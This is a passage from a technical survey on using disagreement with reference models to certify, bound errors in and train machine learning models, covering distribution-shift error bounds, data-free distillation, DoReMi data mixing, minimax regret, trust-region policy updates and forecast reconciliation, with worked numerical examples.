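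Li and colleagues also give a formula for τ. For each layer, it multiplies the size of the change in the weights by the largest value that can enter the layer and by the largest amplification possible in each later layer. τ is the sum of these products. Suppose pruning affects only the first of three layers and changes any neuron's output there by at most 0.01. If each of the other two layers can amplify a difference tenfold, τ is 1, and the pruned network needs a lead of more than 2 for the certificate to carry over.

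Such a formula is easy to compute but quickly becomes loose as networks get deeper. The tools that track the difference layer by layer could give a smaller τ. The paper's experiments test other parts of the verifier, not this transfer, so they don't show how often the pruned network's margin would be large enough.

### Two accurate models must agree where both are accurate

Suppose two models have a squared error of at most 0.01 at every point of some region. Both outputs are then within 0.1 of the correct value y, and the triangle inequality gives

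|f(x) − f0(x)| ≤ |f(x) − y| + |y − f0(x)| ≤ 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2

so the maximum deviation over the region is at most 0.2. The limit on the error has to hold at every point. An average squared error of 0.01 is compatible with a model being completely wrong on one input in a hundred, and the two models could differ by 1 on that input.

The inequality also means that a disagreement between two models is evidence of error, even without labels. If their outputs differ by 0.6 at some input, at least one model is 0.3 or more from the correct value, so its squared error there is at least 0.09. The disagreement alone does not show which model is wrong, and the bound applies only if the input has a single correct value.

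Whether low loss implies small deviation also depends on the scale used to measure deviation. If two models both have a logistic loss of at most 0.1, each gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.905, so their probabilities differ by less than 0.1. Their log-odds could still be 2.3 and 20, since both values give a loss below 0.1. Low logistic loss therefore limits the deviation in probabilities but not in log-odds. In the other direction, a small deviation in log-odds does limit the logistic loss.

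Low worst-case loss does not limit how much two models can disagree outside the region that the loss covers. Suppose a lender has one past approval at a debt score of 0.2 and one denial at 0.8, and each score may be off by 0.1. A rule that approves up to 0.35 and a rule that approves up to 0.65 both get the two cases right under every allowed shift, but they disagree on every applicant between 0.35 and 0.65. More training on the same two cases would not remove this disagreement, because neither case constrains how a rule treats those applicants.

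Robust training limits the loss near the training examples, but a certification set may extend far beyond them. This is why Reznik and colleagues could find images on which highly robust classifiers disagreed.

### Maximum deviation and robust accuracy in practice

Wei and colleagues measured how the two quantities vary together on the Adult Income data, using the eight-leaf decision tree as the reference. They let each normalised feature change by up to 0.1, both for robust accuracy and for the certification set (ε = r = 0.1).

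For logistic regression and additive models, the same feature-by-feature method that gave the maximum deviation also gave the exact robust accuracy. An example counts as robustly correct if the model still gets it right at the lowest possible total score for a positive label, or the highest for a negative one.

The table shows what happened as each type of model became more complex. "Accuracy" refers to unaltered test examples.

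| Type of model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Maximum deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Rises, then falls | Stable, then falls | Rises, then stays high |
| Logistic regression | Rises from 76.4% to about 85%, then levels off | Rises, then falls | Rises beyond 0.94 |
| Additive model | Rises from 85.8% to about 87% | Falls | Changes little |

Logistic regression shows most clearly why neither measure can replace the other. Robust accuracy at first rose with maximum deviation from the reference, then fell once the deviation passed 0.94.

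The size of the coefficients probably explains the change. The simplest model used one feature and was often wrong even on unaltered examples, so using more features improved both kinds of accuracy. Later models differed mainly in having larger coefficients. If every feature can change by 0.1, the log-odds can move by up to 0.1 times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This limit is 1.3 when the sum is 12.9 and 7.9 when it is 79.1. The true shifts are smaller, because a change of 0.1 cannot switch a feature from one category to another, but they also grow with the coefficients.

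For additive models, adding steps improved ordinary accuracy and reduced robust accuracy, but the maximum deviation barely changed. A developer who tracked only the deviation would have missed the loss of robustness.

The loss inequality applies to this comparison because the certification set covers exactly the allowed changes, but the bound is too loose to be useful. With squared error and a maximum deviation of 0.94, it limits the worst-case loss to at most 1.88 above the reference's, and the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway. The evidence also comes from one dataset and one reference, and none of the models were trained for robustness. This evidence is enough to rule out a reliable relationship between the two measures, but not to show how they would relate in models built to resist attacks.

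### Searching for a rival model to limit the error on new data

The results so far concern the largest disagreement or loss at a single input. Disagreement can also help bound a classifier's error rate on a new, unlabelled dataset. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, do this by keeping the inputs fixed and searching over models.

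They begin with a trained classifier h, labelled data of the kind it was trained on (the original data) and unlabelled data from the setting where it will be used (the new data). For any other classifier h′, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, h′) = share of new data on which h and h′ disagree − share of original data on which they disagree

If h′ were a perfect classifier, disagreeing with it would be the same as being wrong. The error of h on the new data therefore equals its error on the original data plus Δ(h, perfect classifier). Nobody has the perfect classifier, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic instead. The critic learns to agree with h on the original data and to disagree with it as often as possible on the new data. If its discrepancy is at least as large as the perfect classifier's, then

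error on new data ≤ error on original data + Δ(h, critic) + allowance for sampling

Suppose h is wrong on 8% of the original data, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of the original data and 25% of the new data. The discrepancy is 22 percentage points, so the limit on h's error on the new data is 30% before the allowance. With 10,000 examples in each dataset and a 1% risk of an unlucky sample, the allowance is 3.4 points. If the new dataset had only 68 examples, as some in the experiments did, the allowance would be nearly 19 points.

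This limit applies to an average, so it does not rule out failure on a small group or under attack.

#### Is the assumption reasonable?

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the perfect classifier's. Rosenfeld and Garg justify this by pointing out that the critic is chosen to make h fail and the correct labels are not, so even a simple critic should be able to find a larger discrepancy. Their critics are linear functions of either h's internal features or its class scores.

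They acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the limit. Someone who doubts the limit for a particular dataset has equal reason to doubt the assumption, and neither can be checked without labels. They reply that some assumption is unavoidable, and that this one is simple enough for people to predict where it might fail.

They themselves predict one such failure with domain-adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to use features that look alike in the original and new data. A critic that uses those features has difficulty agreeing with h on one dataset while disagreeing with it on the other, so its discrepancy is small even if h makes many errors on the new data.

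The experiments covered 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. The table compares the method with the two most accurate of four earlier methods, all of which estimate error from the classifier's confidence. A limit is valid if the true error does not exceed it.

| Method | Average gap from true error | Valid, without domain-adversarial training | Valid, with domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
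| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30.0% | 18.3% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 points | 25.6% | 18.3% |
| Critic using internal features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |
| Critic using class scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Critic using class scores, no sampling allowance | 8.3 points | 75.6% | 41.7% |

The gaps in the second column are for classifiers without domain-adversarial training. The earlier methods were designed to give accurate estimates instead of safe limits, which partly explains their low validity. When Rosenfeld and Garg adjusted these methods to be more cautious, they came fairly close to the intended level of validity on unfamiliar datasets, but their average gaps were larger than the critic method's.

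The predicted failure occurred in a quarter of the domain-adversarial cases when the critic used only class scores. Giving the critic the internal features removed these failures but made the limits much less informative.

#### A weak critic makes the limit too low

An incomplete search is more dangerous here than when it only supplies a lower bound, because the discrepancy it finds is part of an upper bound on the error. If the search misses a large discrepancy, that upper bound may be lower than the true error.

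Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that this problem can persist even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. As with classification errors, training minimises a smooth substitute for the count of disagreements. They prove that a critic can optimise the substitute used by Rosenfeld and Garg without having the largest discrepancy. They designed a substitute without this fault, and critics trained with it had a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the cases tested.

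*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) addresses the opposite error, a limit that is too high. Where the original and new data overlap, training pushes the critic to both agree and disagree with h on the same kind of input. If an input is equally common in both datasets, disagreeing on it does not change the discrepancy. Mishra and Liu find that these conflicting goals make training unstable and produce critics that disagree more than necessary.

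To solve this, they train another classifier to tell the two datasets apart, and give the critic less credit for disagreeing on a new input that could easily have come from the original data. In their experiments, the resulting limits were closer to the true error and remained reliable. The limits also depend on the assumption that h's errors in the overlap between the datasets add no more to its error rate on the new data than on the original data.

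Mishra and Liu also consider what happens if the correct label for an input differs between the two datasets. The limit then needs an extra term, the lowest total error that any one model in the class could have on both. Calculating this term requires labels for the new data, so in practice they assume, as Rosenfeld and Garg do, that an input's correct label is the same in both datasets.

Marchant and colleagues prove that the training objective in *ODD* has the same fault as the original objective. *ODD*'s tighter limits may therefore come partly from critics that missed a larger discrepancy, not only from removing needless disagreement.

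#### Agreement with every good candidate

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a related condition on h. For every model in a class, the share of new inputs on which h and that model disagree must be no more than the model's error on the original data, plus a small allowance. Checking this requires labels only for the original data.

The triangle inequality then limits the error of h. Suppose one candidate is wrong on 3% of the original data and 5% of the new data, and the allowance is 1 percentage point. The condition limits h's disagreement with this candidate to at most 4% of the new data. Since h can be wrong only where it disagrees with the candidate or where the candidate is wrong, its error on the new data is at most 4% + 5% = 9%.

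Small disagreement implies low error in this case, because at least one of the models that h agrees with is accurate on the new data. Checking that the disagreement is small doesn't require knowing which model is accurate, but confirming that at least one of them is would require labels for the new data.

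## Can disagreement with a reference model guide training?

A reference model can do more than help to judge finished models. Developers can also use one while they train another model, and there are three main objectives to choose from:

- **Match the reference:** choose θ to minimise the largest value of D(f(x), f0(x)) over x in C.
- **Minimise the worst excess loss:** choose θ to minimise the largest value, over domains, of (loss of f − loss of f0). A domain is one source or kind of data, such as Wikipedia or program code.
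- **Minimise the worst regret:** choose θ to minimise the largest value, over distributions, of (loss of f − lowest loss that any model in the family can reach on that distribution).

Matching needs no labels, but excess loss and regret do. Regret also has no single reference model, because it compares f on each distribution with the best model for that distribution.

Suppose a partly trained model has these losses in two domains:

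| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's loss | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Reference's loss | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Excess loss | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Plain worst-case training concentrates on A, where the loss is highest. But the reference does only slightly better there, which suggests that A is noisy or difficult and that more training on it would gain little. The model has much more to learn in B. With a step size of 1 and equal starting weights, group DRO's weight update gives A a weight of 0.73 and B a weight of 0.27 if it uses the losses, but 0.38 and 0.62 if it uses the excess losses.

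The reference model's loss is only an estimate of the achievable loss. If a model trained for A alone could reach a loss of 1.2 and a model trained for B alone could reach 0.3, the regrets would be 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B, and A would be the priority after all.

Training a model to match the reference can raise its loss. For example, if the reference gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and the model gives it 0.9, the model's logistic loss is 0.41 lower than the reference's, but matching would pull the model's probability towards 0.6.

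### Training a student where it disagrees with its teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a finished model, the teacher. Data-free distillation does this without the teacher's training data, so it needs another source of inputs. Micaelli and Storkey proposed in 2019 to generate inputs on which the two models disagree. *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (2023), a survey, describes this kind of method as a loop that starts with an untrained student:

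1. Keep both models fixed and adjust a generator, a network that produces images, so that the student and teacher disagree more on its images.
2. Keep the generator fixed and adjust the student to reduce the disagreement.

Micaelli and Storkey measured disagreement by the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's outputs. If the teacher gives one of two classes a probability of 0.9 for an image and the student gives it 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. If the teacher gives that class 0.2 for a second image and the student again gives it 0.5, the divergence is 0.19, so the first image is more useful to the generator.

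The first step is deviation maximisation, with the student as the model under assessment and the teacher as the reference. The certification set is every input the generator can produce. The second step removes the disagreement that the first found. Pei and colleagues also retrained classifiers on images on which they disagreed, but labelled the images by majority vote instead of using a single teacher.

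*Dreaming to Distill* (2019) tested how much searching for disagreement helps a student model learn from its teacher. Its method synthesises images from the teacher without a separate generator, and produces a new batch after every 50 rounds of student training. On CIFAR-10, favouring images on which the student and teacher disagreed raised the students' accuracy by 1% to 10%, to within 2% of the teacher's. The additional images were harder for the student than the earlier ones.

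The generated inputs don't have to look real. *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing* (2020) applied the idea to text, using the MultiNLI task of deciding how two sentences relate. At first the generator only repeated common words, and training on its text lowered the student's accuracy to 56.3%. The researchers then pretrained the generator and added another term to its objective. Its text was still nonsense but used more varied words, and the student reached 65.1%.

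According to the survey, generated samples are not completely reliable, and irrelevant ones transfer less knowledge. A small student may also lose accuracy on real images by matching its teacher on unrealistic ones. *Relation-Guided Adversarial Learning for Data-free Knowledge Transfer* (2024) describes a later version of the loop that steers the generator towards images that are varied within each class and easy to confuse with other classes.

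The other weakness is the amount of computation needed. *Distillation from heterogeneous unlabeled collections* (2022) points out that data-free methods require either thousands of adversarial searches or training a whole generator. Their settings are also hard to tune without data to test them on. The paper therefore proposes selecting inputs from an existing collection of unlabelled images, much as the MAD competition did to compare classifiers.

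### Choosing training data by excess loss

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used excess loss to decide how much text from each domain should go into a language model's training data. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture of the domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, to minimise its worst excess loss over the reference. Record the weight that group DRO gives each domain at every step, and average the weights over the run.
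3. Discard the proxy, and train the large model in the ordinary way on data sampled according to the average weights.

In the main experiment, the two small models had 280 million parameters each and the large one had 8 billion. The data came from The Pile, a text collection with 22 domains. The weight of its main web domain rose from 11% to 61%, while Wikipedia's fell from 9% to 7% and the weight of ArXiv papers fell from 11% to 0.4%.

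The large model's average accuracy on five language tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with The Pile's default mixture. It matched the final accuracy of the model trained on the default mixture after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation for a full run of the large one, so the total needed to reach that accuracy was less than half that of a full run.

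The new mixture lowered the loss in all 22 domains, even those that now supplied less data. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text takes few examples to learn, and that very unpredictable text also takes few because an untrained model's nearly uniform predictions are already close to the best possible. Extra data from the domains in between, they suggest, can then also lower the loss in the other domains.

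Each part of the excess loss was also tested separately to check whether the reference mattered. Using only the proxy's loss favoured the hardest domains, and using only the reference's loss favoured the easiest. Neither improved accuracy as much as using the difference between the two losses.

The size of the small models also affected the result. The table gives the large model's loss per token on new text.

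| Parameters in reference and proxy | Loss in worst domain | Average loss over domains |
|---|---|---|
| Default mixture, no small models | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| 70 million | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| 150 million | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| 280 million | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| 1 billion | 1.58 | 1.54 |

The billion-parameter proxy had a higher loss in all 22 domains than an ordinary model of the same size trained on the default mixture. Yet when Xie and colleagues used the proxy's domain weights to train another billion-parameter model in the ordinary way, that model beat the default one in 19 domains. Their experiments therefore support using worst excess loss to choose data, but give less reason to use it as the objective for a final model. Xie and colleagues suspect that the group DRO optimiser works less well for larger proxies.

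Unlike the stated objective, the algorithm's weight update counts a token's excess loss as zero wherever the proxy does better than the reference, because Group DRO requires nonnegative losses. Suppose the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher on one token and 0.5 lower on another. The true average excess is zero, but the algorithm records 0.25. A domain can therefore gain weight because the two models make different errors, even if the proxy is just as good overall.

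The choice of reference affects the weights too. On another collection, with eight domains, Xie and colleagues began with a reference trained on equal shares of each. The resulting mixture was no better than equal shares. They then trained a new reference on that mixture and repeated the process. The second mixture performed about as well as one that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks, and a third round barely changed the mixture.

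### Comparing with the best model for each distribution

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) compares a model's loss on each distribution with the lowest loss achievable there, instead of with the loss of a finished reference model. This is meant to address a known weakness of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), in which noisy distributions can dominate training.

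They illustrate the problem with two distributions. In one, the outcome is always 0.1. In the other, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5 and no prediction can have an average squared error below 0.25. The family contains only two models, one that always predicts 0.3 and one that always predicts 0.6.

| Prediction | Loss, constant outcome | Loss, random outcome | Worst loss | Worst regret |
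|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO selects 0.6 because it lowers the worst loss, which is on the random outcome, by 0.03. That choice raises the loss on the constant outcome from 0.04 to 0.25. Minimising regret selects 0.3, which is the best available model for the constant outcome and only 0.03 worse than the best for the random one.

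Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that favours DRO. A slightly simplified version has three models, with these losses on two distributions:

| Model | Loss on first | Loss on second | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimising regret selects model 2, although its loss is only 0.01 lower than model 3's on the first distribution and 0.5 higher on the second. This happens because model 1 has zero loss on the first distribution, which gives both other models high regret there. Agarwal and Zhang warn that this could happen in practice if the best model for one distribution has a low loss because it overfits.

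Their main theoretical result is that the worst regret of a model learned from n examples exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most on the order of B/√n, where B is the largest factor by which any distribution in the set can increase an example's weight. If a group makes up 5% of the training data, a distribution containing only that group gives each of its examples 20 times the weight, so B is 20. With squared loss and a convex family of models, the bound improves to the order of B/n. For 10,000 examples and B = 20, the two bounds are 0.2 and 0.002, ignoring constant factors.

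Regret takes more computation than excess loss because it requires estimating the lowest achievable loss for every distribution. The algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of distributions and to the square of the number of examples. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) addresses how to compute objectives of this type.

### Limiting how far a policy moves from its predecessor

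In reinforcement learning, a policy is a model that gives a probability to each possible action in each state. Training runs the current policy to gather data, then adjusts the policy to collect more reward. A large change can lead the new policy into states that the old one rarely visited, where estimates of each action's value may be wrong.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, limit this risk by treating the old policy as a reference. They prove that

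reward of new policy ≥ estimated reward − C × (max over states of the KL divergence between old and new policy)

The reward is estimated as if the new policy visited each state as often as the old one did, and the penalty allows for the resulting error. For the old policy, the divergence is zero and the estimate is exact, so a new policy that raises the right-hand side must earn more reward. Repeating this step gives a sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls.

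The constant C is 4Mγ/(1 − γ)². M is the largest difference between an action's value and the policy's average value in the same state, and γ is the number a reward's value is multiplied by for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times M. With a penalty this large, the formula can guarantee an improvement only if the largest divergence is below about 0.000026. At that limit, the probability of one of two equally likely actions can rise from 50% to about 50.4%.

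Schulman and colleagues therefore dropped the penalty and set a limit δ on the divergence. A limit at every state would follow the theory more closely but would create too many constraints to solve, so they limited the average divergence over the states that the old policy visits. In their experiments on simulated robots, δ was 0.01, enough for an action's probability to rise from 50% to about 57%.

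They could compare the two limits only on a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart with a six-parameter policy. Learning was somewhat slower with the limit on the largest divergence, and they concluded that limiting the average has a similar effect. On harder tasks, the method with the average limit learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk. A related method with a fixed penalty on the divergence could not make the robots hop or walk forward.

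A limit on average divergence gives little protection in any one state. Suppose the old policy visits 1,000 states equally often and always brakes in one of them. If the new policy behaves identically in the other 999, a limit of 0.01 on the average allows a divergence of 10 in that state, where the probability of braking could fall from 100% to 0.005%. This could happen even if the new policy earns a good average reward.

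*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that the average limit also caps how much an update can reduce performance. The cap depends on δ and applies to total expected reward, so it doesn't limit the change in a particular state either.

The same substitution appears in recent work on language models. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with the maximum taken over prompts. Its training constraint instead uses the average over a batch, which is easier to compute. The paper also notes that the guarantee holds for the KL divergence in either direction.

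### Using data to settle a disagreement between two models

Sometimes there is no reason to trust one model more than the other. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that if the two models disagree on enough cases, data can prove at least one of them wrong and be used to correct it.

Suppose two models predict the probability that a borrower will repay, and they differ by more than ε for a share α of borrowers. The procedure, called Reconcile, repeats these steps:

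1. Divide those borrowers into the ones for whom the first model's prediction is higher and the ones for whom it is lower.
2. For each group, compare each model's average prediction with the actual repayment rate.
3. Find the model and group for which the squared gap, multiplied by the group's share of all borrowers, is largest.
4. Shift that model's predictions for the group by the size of the gap, so that their average matches the repayment rate.

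At least one group contains a share of α/2 or more. The two models' average predictions for it differ by at least ε, so the actual rate must be at least ε/2 away from one of them. Correcting that model lowers its average squared error by at least

(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8

For example, suppose the models differ by more than 0.2 for 10% of borrowers. For 6% of all borrowers, the first model predicts an average repayment rate of 0.70 and the second predicts 0.40, while the actual rate is 0.45. Lowering the first model's predictions for this group by 0.25 reduces its squared error by 0.06 × 0.25² = 0.00375, compared with the guaranteed minimum of 0.0005.

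Each correction lowers the error of one model, and an error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. It ends when the models differ by more than ε on less than a fraction α of cases. The process needs data that is new to both models. The amount does not depend on how complicated the models are, but it grows as 1/(α³ε²), so halving α requires about eight times as much data.

Reconciliation needs a large region of disagreement because a single outcome cannot show which model's probability was wrong. Deviation maximisation may find one unusual borrower on whom two models' predicted probabilities differ by 0.9, but there will be at most one outcome to check them against. Reconciliation works on common disagreements and leaves the rare, extreme ones to an expert.

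Roth and colleagues emphasise that the procedure guarantees that the models will agree, but not that they will be right. If both models predict a 0.7 chance of repayment for borrowers who repay half the time, the procedure finds no disagreement and leaves the error uncorrected. They also consider the people about whom the models still disagree, who are few enough that an institution could send their cases to a panel of experts or use the prediction more favourable to them.

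The corrected model may no longer have its original form. It has to compare the two models' predictions for a borrower to decide whether a correction applies. A small decision tree reconciled with a neural network would therefore need the network's predictions to make its own, and would lose the simplicity that made it easy to check.

A lower squared error doesn't always lead to better decisions. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, construct a case with two equally common kinds of patient, one always healthy and the other always ill. A hospital treats anyone whose predicted probability of illness is above 0.5. With one choice of numbers, the predictions are:

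| Model | Healthy patients | Ill patients | Squared error | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, before correction | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 | Half |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | All |
| First, after correction | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | All |

The first model's average prediction is 0.3, but half of the patients are ill, so Reconcile adds 0.2 to every prediction. The squared error falls and the two models agree, but the hospital treats exactly the wrong patients.

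Du and colleagues' alternative, ReDCal, finds cases where the two models recommend different actions. It corrects one model's average prediction on those cases, then adjusts the predictions further until they give accurate estimates of the loss from each recommended action. They tested it with pairs of image classifiers on ImageNet and on photographs of skin lesions, where the decision was whether to treat. ReDCal reduced the loss from decisions on new images more than Reconcile did, but it reduced the squared error less.

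### Does the new model inherit the reference's errors?

The main objection to training a new model against a reference is that it will learn the reference's mistakes. This objection holds when the new model is trained to match the reference. If the maximum deviation over the certification set falls to zero, the new model gives the reference's output for every input in the set, including those the reference gets wrong. *Absolute Zero-Shot Learning* (2022), which also transfers knowledge without real data, therefore treats the teacher's accuracy as the upper limit for the student's.

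Adding labels to the objective reduces the error a model picks up from its reference but does not remove it. One such objective is (f − y)² + w(f − f0)², where f is the model's prediction, y is the label, f0 is the reference's prediction, and w is the weight on matching the reference. If an event happens 30% of the time and the reference predicts 0.7, the best prediction for this objective is 0.5 at w = 1 and 0.6 at w = 3. The model's error is half of the reference's in the first case and three quarters in the second.

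Matching the reference also makes the deviation less useful for finding errors, the purpose Wei and colleagues proposed it for. Comparing two models cannot reveal an error that both make, and a perfect copy makes all the same errors as its reference.

A proved upper bound on the deviation, and the limit on loss that follows from it, are still valid after such training. A small deviation found by a search is much weaker evidence if training used the same search, because training may have removed only the disagreements that this search can find. Similarly, training against a single-step attack left Mądry and colleagues' network with no robustness to PGD. An assessor would need a different search to find any remaining disagreements, and a different reference to find the errors that both models share.

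The objection mostly does not apply to excess loss, because the data still determine what counts as an error. The reference's loss does not depend on θ, so subtracting it does not change the direction of improvement within each domain. It only affects how much weight each domain receives, and the new model can still outperform the reference. However, the new model can neglect the same domains as the reference. In the opening example, the reference's poor result in A made that domain look harder than it was, so training on excess loss would have given it too little weight.

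Regret also avoids this, because it has no finished model to copy and compares the model on each distribution with the best that any model in the family can do. But if every model in the family does badly on some distribution, the regret there is close to zero, so training does little to improve the model on it.

Limiting how far each update can move the policy slows the correction of an error but doesn't prevent it. The reward determines the direction of each update, and the limit is measured from the latest policy rather than the original, so many small updates can add up to a large change.

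Reconciliation only partly avoids this problem. The data determine which model to correct, but the correction applies to that model's average over a group, not to each prediction. In the hospital example, the first model ended up with exactly the second model's predictions, and so made the same wrong decisions. Errors that both models shared from the start also remain. Because reconciliation makes the two models agree, comparing them again reveals little, and a useful check needs a third model developed separately. Roth and colleagues allow for this by attaching a fixed set of test data to a model, so that anyone can challenge its average prediction for a group. If the group is large enough and the prediction is far enough from the actual rate, the model has to change.
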